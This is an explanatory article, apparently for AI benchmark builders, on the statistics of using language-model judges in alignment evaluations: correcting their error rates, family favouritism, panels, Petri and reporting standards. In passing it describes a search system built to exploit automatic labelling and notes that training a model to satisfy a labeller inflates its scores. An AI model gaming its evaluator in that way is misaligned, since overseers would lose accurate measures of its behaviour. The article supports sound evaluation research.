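The model flagged 6% of the audited responses that people did not flag, and people flagged 3% that the model did not. The model's rate is therefore 3 points too high, and subtracting this difference gives a corrected rate of 9%.

This estimate is right on average, but it is less precise than one that ignores the model. Its variance has one part from the 5,000 model labels and another from the 200 differences:

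0.12 × 0.88 / 5,000 + (0.09 − 0.03²) / 200

The square root gives a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The 200 human labels alone also give a rate of 9%, with a standard error of √(0.09 × 0.91 / 200), or 2.0 points. Adding thousands of model labels made the estimate slightly less precise, because the differences between the two sets of labels vary more than the human labels do.

The remedy is to give the model's labels less weight:

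corrected rate = people's rate on the audited responses + w × (model's rate on all responses − model's rate on the audited responses)

If the model flags 14% of the audited responses but 12% of all responses, the audited subset probably has a higher rate of violations than the full set, so the formula lowers the violation rate estimated from the human labels. The weight w sets the size of this adjustment. At w = 0 the formula uses only the human labels, and at w = 1 it is the unweighted correction.

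With unlimited model labels, the best weight is the share of flagged responses that are violations minus the share of passed responses that are violations. Here that is 50% minus 3.4%, or 0.47, and having only 5,000 model labels lowers it to 0.45. A weight of 0.45 reduces the standard error to 1.7 points. If the best weight is below about 0.5, the unweighted correction is worse than using the human labels alone. When violations are rare, this happens whenever fewer than about half of the labeller's flags are correct.

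All four methods give 9% in this example, but their precision differs.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Correction from error rates | 3.3 points |
| Unweighted prediction-powered inference | 2.2 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 2.0 points |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | 1.7 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the ranking of the two prediction-powered methods and the error-rate correction holds generally. In large samples, even the unweighted prediction-powered method is more precise than the error-rate correction, and no standard method is more precise than the weighted one for yes/no labels.

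The error-rate correction does poorly when violations are rare. Lee and colleagues worked out when it beats human labels alone, assuming unlimited model labels and a labeller that is equally accurate on violations and honest responses. By their formula, a labeller that is right 90% of the time helps only if the true violation rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 5%, the labeller has to be right about 96% of the time to help.

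The advantage of the error-rate correction is that it can reuse an older audit. If that audit contained a larger share of violations than the current benchmark, prediction-powered inference would be biased, but the error-rate correction would still work as long as the labeller's error rates had not changed. An audit that deliberately includes extra flagged transcripts still needs the sampling weights described earlier. For a ranking, it is usually better to draw a fresh random sample from each evaluated model and use a weighted correction.

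### Why a labeller saves at most about half the human labels

In the example, weighting makes 200 human labels as informative as about 274. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved an upper limit on this gain in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. They assume that every label is yes or no, that people label a random sample, that the labelling model labels any number of further responses, and that the estimate is unbiased. They also assume that the method uses only the labels, not the content of the prompts.

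Let ρ be the correlation between the human and model labels for one evaluated model. The theorem has two parts:

- No unbiased method can make n human labels worth more than n / (1 − ρ²). In other words, the labelling model can save at most a share ρ² of the human labels.
- If the labelling model agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gives a good response, then ρ² is at most 0.5.

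The proof of the first part uses three numbers that fully describe the problem: the true rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. Responses that people have audited provide information about all three, while the rest provide information only about the flagged rate. Given the total information, the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics, sets the lowest variance that any unbiased estimate can have. Dorner and colleagues calculated this minimum and found that weighted prediction-powered inference achieves it.

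For the second part, they wrote ρ² in terms of the evaluated model's score, the labeller's agreement with people and the share of bad responses that the labeller catches. They then looked for the largest value ρ² could take. It is highest when the labeller catches every bad response and its agreement rate equals the evaluated model's score. If both equal x, then

ρ² = (2x − 1) / 2x

which approaches 0.5 as x approaches 1, but never reaches it.

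Suppose a model deceives in 5% of its transcripts, and a labeller flags all of those transcripts plus an equal number of honest ones. The model's score and the labeller's agreement are both 95%, so ρ² is 0.9 / 1.9, or 0.47. Half of the labeller's flags are wrong, and only people can establish which ones.

Dorner and colleagues describe the condition as the labeller being no better at its task than the evaluated model is at its own. In an alignment benchmark, even a very capable labeller can meet this condition, because most models behave well most of the time. If a model behaves well in 97% of scenarios, the limit applies unless the labeller agrees with people more than 97% of the time. In the running example, L agrees with people 95% of the time. L and the people flag the same share of transcripts, so ρ equals Cohen's kappa, which is 0.47, and L could save at most 22% of the human labels.

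The savings were usually below the limit in the researchers' own tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, the savings from using GPT-4's verdicts came close to a factor of two for some models but never exceeded it.

A labeller can save more human labels if judging behaviour is easier than behaving well. If it makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model commits violations, the maximum saving rises to a factor of four. On MMLU, using the labeller's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts also increased the saving, but it stayed below a factor of two for models about as good as the labeller. Applying the correction separately within each of the test's 57 subjects rarely raised it above two.

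Because of these limits, ranking models with similar scores takes many human labels. To distinguish a model that deceives in 3% of scenarios from one that deceives in 4%, a builder would need about 2,600 human labels per model if the two samples are independent. Even half that number would be about 1,300 per model. Giving both models the same scenarios can help, because some of the chance variation cancels out. The builder can also choose the weights that estimate the gap between two models most precisely. But Dorner and colleagues warn that using different weights for each pair can produce contradictory rankings, in which C beats D, D beats E and E beats C.

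### Correcting for favouritism without human labels

A cheaper idea is to estimate the judge's bias from its own verdicts and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show why this fails when a judge compares responses in pairs. A common model of such verdicts assumes that the probability of choosing response a over response b depends on

quality of a − quality of b + c × (x of a − x of b)

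Here x is 1 if a response has some feature, such as extra elaboration, and 0 if it doesn't, and c is the judge's bias towards that feature. (The full model also includes a preference for whichever response appears first, which the builder can measure by switching the order.) Raising the estimated quality of every response with the feature and lowering c by the same amount leaves all the predicted verdicts unchanged, so no number of these comparisons can show how much of the judge's preference is bias and how much reflects quality.

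Xu and colleagues tested this with 48 sets of real verdicts on answers that differed in elaboration. The verdicts contained no information about the size of the bias, even with 26 times as many comparisons. They note that x could also stand for membership in the judge's model family. If L prefers responses from A and B, its verdicts alone can't show whether those responses are better or L is biased towards them. The difference-in-differences test avoids this problem only by using other judges.

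Software can still produce a "corrected" score by adding an assumption that quality is unrelated to the feature. This assumption was false for a set of news summaries in which the longer ones really were better, and the correction made it harder to find the best summaries. Correcting for family membership would cause the same problem if models from the judge's family really did behave better, because it would remove part of their real lead.

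A builder can measure the bias by showing the judge the same content with and without the feature. This worked for elaboration. For family preference, a builder could have an unrelated model rewrite a response in the style of the judge's family, but that would detect only a preference for style, not misconceptions that the judge shares with other models in its family.

The other solution is to collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected verdicts agree with them at least as well as the raw verdicts do. With ten or more trusted labels, this rule never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 trials at each sample size, though the results rule out only failure rates above 6%. The rule also rejected many useful corrections, approving 34% of them with ten labels and 59% with 40.

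### Keeping the error rates within bounds

Dorner and colleagues' limit applies only to unbiased estimates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a small bias to reduce random error. Their method uses the audited responses to calculate plausible ranges for the judge's sensitivity and false-flag rate. It then finds the true rate, and the error rates within those ranges, that best fit all the human and model labels. This stops a handful of unusual human labels from producing an implausible estimate.

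The tests used SafeRLHF, a set of responses with human safety labels, and a set of toxic comments. The method reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and random error, by up to about 9%, about as much as adding 10% more human labels would. Grouping responses by the judge's confidence and applying the method to each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%. This version requires a judge whose confidence varies with difficulty, which was not the case in Maddula's study.

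If the ranges are wrong, more data won't remove the resulting bias. A builder should therefore calculate them from an audit of each evaluated model, since ranges borrowed from other models would bring back the problem of shared error rates. Shen and colleagues also show that mistakes about the false-flag rate matter most when violations are rare. At a true violation rate of 5%, an error of one percentage point in the false-flag rate shifts the result 19 times as much as the same error in sensitivity.

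### When the audit is small

Many builders can afford only a few dozen human labels per model. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to test which methods still work with so few labels, and released the results as a free software tool, evalstats. The tool reports no corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels per evaluated model, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. A judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, which makes each human label as informative as about one and a half labels without the judge. If ρ² is below 0.2, the builder should discard the judge's verdicts and use the human labels alone. L is barely worth using, because its ρ² of 0.22 is just above that cutoff.

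High agreement with people does not remove the need for correction. In one simulation with yes/no labels, using a judge with a kappa of 0.81 led to false claims of a difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%. Arawjo also gives a simulated example in which a judge scores the written feedback from two versions of a job-interview practice tool out of 25. The judge's agreement with people looks excellent, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it rewards length. One version writes more plainly and is better by 1.5 points, but the judge scores it 0.08 points lower than the other. After a correction based on 15 human labels per version, the plainer version leads by 1.43 points. Favouritism towards a model family could distort a comparison in the same way.

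Some common statistical tools fail on small samples. With few labels, the best weight for the judge's verdicts can't be estimated reliably, so evalstats adjusts its estimate to allow for the uncertainty. For samples under 100, Arawjo also advises against bootstrap confidence intervals, which are computed by resampling the data many times, because most versions of the method gave intervals that were too narrow. Fiedler uses the bootstrap throughout, so a builder who follows that paper's method needs a larger audit.

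Thirty labels are still very few when violations are rare. If a model deceives in 5% of its transcripts, a random sample of 30 contains no violations about 21% of the time. If the labeller also flags none of the 30, its labels match the human labels exactly, and the correction treats it as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to each model's audit, one that the labeller wrongly flags and one that it wrongly passes, and disclosing this. The estimated bias stays at zero, but the confidence interval then allows for labeller mistakes.

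## Testing whether the ranking survives a change of labeller

A builder can find out which parts of the ranking depend on the labelling model by labelling the same transcripts in several ways and comparing the rankings. This works even when an audit is too small to settle each model's score.

### Ranking the same transcripts again

1. Run the original labelling model at least five times on the same transcripts with identical settings.
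2. Rank the models by the human labels on the audited transcripts, and by the labelling model's verdicts on those same transcripts. Comparing 300 human labels with 1,000 model labels would mix up a change of labeller with a change of sample.
3. Have labelling models from at least two other families label every transcript, and rank the models under each labeller alone.
4. Average the labellers' scores and rank the models again, leaving out each family's labellers in turn.
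5. Measure the uncertainty with a bootstrap. Draw scenarios at random with replacement, keeping all the transcripts and labels for a scenario together, and rebuild every ranking. After 1,000 or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

The first step is needed because a labelling model's verdicts can change between runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each, with the model version fixed and the temperature (the randomness setting) at zero. On 500 chatbot prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro about 5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. Gemini's top places were the same in every run, but the two Sonnet judges changed their own top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs. If one labeller's ranking changes that much between runs, a similar difference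 between two labellers is little evidence that the choice of labeller affects the ranking.

In the running example, suppose two more models label all 1,000 transcripts. L2 belongs to D's family, and L3 is unrelated to any of the five evaluated models.

| Model | People | L | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (L's family) | 12 | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| B (L's family) | 14 | 4 | 15 | 13 |
| C | 6 | 13 | 7 | 6 |
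| D (L2's family) | 8 | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| E | 10 | 16 | 10 | 9 |

These flags produce the following rankings, best model first.

| Labels | Ranking | Kendall's tau with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | C, D, E, A, B | 1.0 |
| L alone | A, B, C, D, E | −0.2 |
| L2 alone | D, C, E, A, B | 0.8 |
| L3 alone | C, E, D, A, B | 0.8 |
| Average of all three | A, C, D, B, E | 0.2 |
| Average without L | C, D, E, A, B | 1.0 |
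| Average without L2 | A, B, C, D, E | −0.2 |
| Average without L3 | A, D, B, C, E | −0.2 |

Leaving out L changes the winner from A to C, so the result depends on L. But without the human labels, the builder couldn't tell whether L was wrong or L2 and L3 shared a mistake.

All three labelling models agree on only two of the ten pairs (A beats B, and C beats E). If the builder has no reason to prefer one labeller, the other eight pairs should count as ties, meaning that the benchmark doesn't determine their order. If the human audit shows that L misses violations by models related to it, the builder can drop L. L2 and L3 agree on eight pairs, so the builder can then report that C, D and E all beat A and that A beats B, though D's rank among the top three remains undetermined.

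The bootstrap can add more ties. In Ayyagari's results, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to tell the models apart. This was mainly because the number of prompts was limited, so nearly the same problem would have remained with a perfectly consistent judge.

Tau is easier to interpret as the share of model pairs that change order, which is (1 − tau) / 2 when there are no ties. A tau of 0.9 means that 5% of pairs change order. With five models, a single reversed pair lowers tau to 0.8, so results for a benchmark with few models should list the pairs that changed.

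Rankings based on different people's labels don't match perfectly either. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, cite an older comparison in which two independent sets of human labels produced rankings of search systems with a tau of 0.90, although kappa between the labels was only 0.52. They suggest a tau of 0.9 as a minimum for replacing human labels with a model's.

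### Evidence from search engines

Search researchers have compared human and model labels on far more systems than alignment researchers have. Much of their evidence comes from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations in which every system answers the same queries from the same collection of documents. Assessors label how relevant the returned passages are, and a system scores well if it puts the most relevant passages first.

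*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) re-examined the results of a 2024 TREC evaluation of 75 systems. The organisers had collected labels from people and from UMBRELA, a tool that uses a language model to grade relevance, and had concluded that the tool could replace people. The middle column below gives the tau between the system rankings produced by the two sets of labels.

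| Systems compared | Systems as submitted | Systems re-ordered by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | Not reported |
| Best 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Best 10 | Not reported | 0.38 |
| Best 5 | Not reported | −0.40 |

The 15 weakest systems raise the overall figure because any labeller can tell them from the rest. Among the best 20, about a quarter of the pairs change order when UMBRELA's labels replace human ones. The system ranked first with UMBRELA's labels came fifth with human labels, and the one ranked first with human labels came sixth with UMBRELA's. Some of this may be chance, since people had labelled only 27 queries. Two groups of people might also disagree about such closely matched systems.

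Individual systems can be badly misplaced even when tau is high. One system scored 0.81 with model labels and 0.63 with human labels. A University of Waterloo team entered a system designed to exploit automatic labelling by grading passages with GPT-4o and putting the highest-graded ones first. It came fifth with UMBRELA's labels and 28th with human labels.

The last column of the table simulates what would happen if every team did something similar. Clarke and Dietz re-ordered each system's results by UMBRELA's labels, then scored them with both those labels and human labels. The re-ordering raised the systems' scores under human labels, so UMBRELA's labels were useful for improving the systems, but they were no longer any use for measuring them. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels and 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels, and among the best five, seven of the ten pairs were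 in the wrong order.

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested whether model judges favour search systems that themselves use language models. They compared seven such systems with six "oracle" rankings. To build the oracles, they sorted passages by their human labels and then, in five of the six, swapped some good results with bad ones. The perfect oracle and the three with the smallest errors beat all seven systems when scored with human labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most capable judge, ranked all seven systems above all six oracles.

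This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the oracles had an unfair advantage. They used the same human labels they were later scored against, just as the re-ordered systems in Clarke and Dietz's simulation used UMBRELA's. A second group of people would also have scored the oracles lower, though perhaps not below every real system. Comparing only the real systems avoids this problem. On the 2020 queries, the only system that used Gemini ranked third of the seven under human labels but first under each of the three larger Gemini judges.

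In Balog and colleagues' results, tau also depended heavily on which systems were compared. With the 2020 queries, the tau between the ranking from Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels and the ranking from people's labels was 0.87 for the six oracles alone and 0.14 for all 14 systems.

Alignment benchmarks should report tau separately for the leading models, because a few very weak models can make any labeller look reliable. A close parallel to the simulation arises when a developer trains a model to satisfy a labelling model. The training may improve the model's behaviour, but that labeller's verdicts will exaggerate the improvement.

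Other findings from search evaluation may not carry over to alignment benchmarks. Search systems choose from the same passages, so a wrong label affects every system that returned the passage. In an alignment test, each model writes its own transcripts, which gives a labeller more chance to treat models differently. Balog and colleagues found no sign that Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred passages rewritten by another Gemini model, but they tested only its relevance labels, and its honesty labels could be more biased.

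A judge's performance on one benchmark is a poor guide to its performance on another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared judges across three benchmarks, and their ranking differed between benchmarks. Of the 16 judges tested on both MT-Bench and a harder benchmark, most changed their verdicts more often on the harder one when the two answers swapped places. For three judges, this rate rose at least 2.4-fold.

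### Changing the judge of a chatbot ranking

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, ran a test much closer to the procedure above. They had five models judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena in both presentation orders. The comparisons covered nine chatbots, and each came with a user's vote. Before collecting the verdicts, they predicted that the judges' median tau with the human ranking would be above 0.8.

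| Judge | Kappa with users' votes | Tau with users' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 |

The median was 0.67, so the prediction failed. Han and Kim ran GPT-6 Luna with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result. The two largest Claude models also matched users less well than the cheaper Haiku did. Users may reward presentation where a stronger judge notices a mistake, so matching users less well doesn't make the larger models' verdicts worse. But choosing the strongest judge doesn't guarantee that its ranking will match people's.

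A high tau doesn't rule out family preference either. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite tied for the highest tau, yet it favoured its own developer's chatbots more than any other judge did. This distorted the ranking only slightly because users had also put a Google chatbot first. The same preference could distort the ranking much more on a benchmark where Google's models behaved worse. The difference-in-differences test is therefore still needed even when the rankings agree.

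Han and Kim also tested the common safeguard of accepting a result only if a judge from another developer reproduces it. They looked at 23 pairs of chatbots for which users had a clear favourite. Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked that favourite in 22 pairs and got the same pair wrong, so requiring them to agree changed nothing. Luna reached a clear result on 14 pairs and was right on only seven. Requiring Haiku to confirm Luna's results removed most of the mistakes, but left a result for only eight of the 23 pairs.

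A second judge can expose a bad one, but two judges that agree may both be wrong. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge didn't help much. Haiku and Flash-Lite usually needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce users' preference between two chatbots, while Opus failed on eight of the 23 pairs at every sample size tested.

Changing the judge can affect scores and rankings differently, and the effect can vary by metric. In *Omni-Persona* (2026), a test of personalised assistants, a new judge changed the scores more than the main ranking, but a ranking on a second metric was more sensitive. On MT-Bench, *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that three of five evaluated models could come first, depending on the judge. A builder should therefore repeat the test for every ranking in the paper.

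When the ranking changes, reading the transcripts on which the labellers disagree may help explain why. Anthropic re-graded its test of political even-handedness with GPT-5. Its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that Claude and GPT-5 interpreted the grading criteria differently. Claude seemed to put more weight on whether paired responses to opposing political requests were equal in substance and presentation. Neither grader is necessarily wrong in such a case, so the rubric needs to be clearer.

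### Panels of labelling models

A builder can combine several labellers instead of choosing one. A panel usually takes the majority verdict for yes/no labels and the mean or median for scores. The choice between mean and median matters in the running example, where the mean puts A first because L gives it so few flags. The median number of flags is 7 for C, 10 for D and E, 11 for A and 13 for B, which matches the human ranking except for the tie between D and E. But the median would not help if two of the three labellers made L's mistakes.

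The case for panels rests on judges making different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. With correlated errors, a panel of n judges carries only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. However many judges join the panel, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ.

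In Kohli's study of nine judges from seven families, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.39 on the main set of language-inference items, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% expected if the judges had erred independently. The best single judge was right 71.8% of the time on the same items, and on two other sets it was more accurate than the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

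LLM judges also make correlated errors on safety labels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.60 on 300 pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, which makes the three judges equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 68% of the pairs, slightly below their individual average of 71%. A panel of 11 that also included Gemini models and small open-weight models was equivalent to 3.1 independent judges and was right on 71%. Mixing strong and weak judges made the errors more varied but hardly improved the labels.

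Panels can also make a result look too certain. Ten judges who each label 100 items produce 1,000 votes, but the benchmark still has 100 items. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, a difference was significant when the test counted every vote separately but not when it counted items.

A panel is most useful when its members are biased in different directions. If three judges from different families each favour their own relatives, averaging reduces each preference to a third, but models with no relative on the panel are still at a disadvantage. A panel also protects a builder who doesn't know which judge is best. In Han and Kim's study, the majority vote of five judges did better than the typical judge but worse than the two best.

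*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) goes further by not letting judges score models from their own family. This prevents family preference but can be unfair in another way. Suppose there are three judges from different families, and one gives every model 6 points more than the other two. Models from the other two families gain 3 points in their average score, because the lenient judge is one of the two that score them. Models from the lenient judge's own family gain nothing. Unless the benchmark's builder adjusts for each judge's leniency, it is safer to use the same panel for every model, with no judge from any evaluated family.

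*CoEval* can also give more weight to judges that agree with the rest of the panel. This needs no human labels and reliably removes a judge that answers at random. When checked against known correct answers, the method's ranking of 13 models was almost correct (Spearman correlation 0.95). *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) has a similar aim. But if most judges share a misconception, a judge that doesn't share it will look unreliable and lose influence. Kohli found that standard weighting methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that panels lost through shared errors, even when the methods had access to the correct answers.

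*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise found that, across seven sets of labels, no panel that took the median score was clearly more accurate than its best member.

A benchmark builder without human labels doesn't know which jury member is best. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, collected human labels for a safety test about psychosis. Four models responded to 16 messages describing delusions or hallucinations. Two people checked each of the 64 responses against seven yes/no criteria, such as whether it validated the delusion, and settled disagreements by discussion. The three LLM judges came from outside the evaluated models' families.

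| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| The two people with each other | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the final human labels | 0.75 |
| Majority of the three judges | 0.74 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.56 |

On average, the panel did about as well as its best member and much better than its worst, but its kappa varied widely between criteria. It was 0.97 on whether a response failed to recommend professional help and 0.34 on whether it encouraged or embellished the delusion. A ranking on the first criterion would be far more trustworthy than one on the second, and a combined safety score would mix the two.

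These figures are based on 64 responses per criterion. The two people had no clinical training, although clinicians had helped write the criteria. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the four evaluated models, had rewritten the original case descriptions as first-person messages, so a provenance table would list it as a writer, even though none of the judges was related to it.

### When all the judges agree

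*Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for judges. GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview graded the answers against the official marking criteria. The four graders ranked the models almost identically, with a Kendall's W of 0.984, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Leaving out any one grader barely changed the ranking, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.976 between the new ranking and the full one.

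No person graded any answers, so these figures show only that the judges agree with one another. Four judges that all rewarded length would also produce nearly identical rankings, and Pires and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is not correctness. Average scores run from 1.82 to 6.97 out of 10, and this wide range of ability also makes it easier for the judges to agree on a ranking, as it did in the search evaluation.

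One test checked whether the four judges could recognise an excellent answer. GPT-5.2 wrote answers with access to the marking criteria, and all four judges gave them nearly full marks. This shows that the judges can identify an answer that covers all the criteria, which is easier than ranking ordinary answers that each cover some of them.

The four judges are also in the ranking, in first, third, fourth and fifth place. Two of them are Google models, so leaving out one judge at a time always leaves at least one Google judge. When both are left out and only the published scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude are averaged, the top six models stay in the same order, so Google's first and second places don't depend on Google's judges.

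The next three places are less secure. Claude 4.5 Opus is third, GPT-5.1 fourth and Gemini 2.5 Pro fifth, but GPT-5.1, as a judge, ranks itself above Claude, and the judges are split two to two on whether GPT-5.1 is better than Gemini. Under the rule for ties, the benchmark doesn't establish whether GPT-5.1 is better or worse than either model, despite a W of 0.984.

### How Petri changed its judges

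Petri, the Anthropic tool that helped produce some of Petrova and Burden's scenarios, is a useful alignment case because its builders changed several parts of this process. An auditor model plays out a scenario with the evaluated model, inventing the user's messages and any tool results. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception.

For Petri's first release, in October 2025, Anthropic compared 14 models on 111 scenarios. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the lowest-risk model, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional" because of the small number of scenarios and the limits of using current models as auditors. It advised users to read transcripts as well as scores. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it also conceded that the judges were often based on the same models Petri was testing and might inherit their biases.

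Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) widened the set of labellers. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran 181 scenarios with every evaluated model. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then scored every transcript, giving 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 performed best, and about equally well.

Averaging over three judges reduces the effect of any one judge's favouritism to a third. The second auditor addresses a different problem, because an auditor influences what the evaluated model does, and changing the judge can't undo that. But the two leading models come from the two developers that supplied both an auditor and a judge. The release reports averages over the judges, which don't show whether the same models would lead under Gemini 3 Pro alone. Publishing a separate ranking for each of the six auditor-judge pairs would show this, using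 the existing scores. A bootstrap should resample the 181 scenarios, since a model's six scores on one scenario are closely related.

Adding more model judges can't reveal a mistake that all three current judges make, and the release includes no comparison with human labels. A few hundred blind human labels would therefore be more informative than a fourth model judge.

In May 2026, Anthropic released a third version of Petri and handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, so that the results would be "seen as neutral and credible". Anthropic no longer controls the standard scenarios and scoring instructions of a test that ranks its own models. This matters because whoever writes the items can gain an advantage even when the labels are right, as *SILENCER* and Xu, Agrawal and colleagues found.

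Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version, still uses a judge model to score transcripts, so the handover doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. A Claude judge has the same tendencies whoever maintains the software. Anyone who publishes a ranking made with Petri still has to choose the auditor and judge models and test whether the ranking depends on those choices.

### What a benchmark paper should report

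The guidance from the international network NAAIMES calls for a human audit of model judges. Ayyagari proposes reporting at least five runs per judge, how often verdicts change between runs, which neighbouring ranks the data can separate, and results under more than one judge. Together with the tests described above, this suggests the following list:

- The exact version of every model that wrote, filtered or labelled items, its settings and instructions, and any evaluated models related to it.
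- The size of the human audit, how the builder drew the sample, and whether people labelled before seeing a model's answer.
- Agreement between people, and between people and the labelling model, for each kind of label. For yes/no labels, this should include recall and false flags for each evaluated model.
- The ranking under human labels, under each labelling model alone, and with each family's labellers left out.
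- Kendall's tau for all the models and for the leading group, with bootstrap intervals and the names of any pairs that changed order.
- The difference-in-differences result for every family that supplied a labeller.
- The rule for combining verdicts and the rule for declaring ties, both fixed before the builder sees the ranking.
- Every individual verdict, so that other people can repeat the analysis with a different panel.

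*Omni2Web* (2026), a benchmark of website building, reports several of these checks. Its builders re-scored six models with two other judges. One left the order unchanged, and the other shifted scores by an average of five points but reversed only one of the 15 pairs. They also checked whether judges favoured models from their own family, and collected blind human ratings of 1,451 steps. Changing the weights of the score's components moved one model from thirteenth to fifth, and they warn readers not to make much of the middle ranks.

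Relabelling with another model costs little compared with human labelling. Han and Kim paid about $157 for all of their roughly 60,000 model verdicts. Long transcripts would cost more, but the human audit will remain the main expense for most benchmarks.
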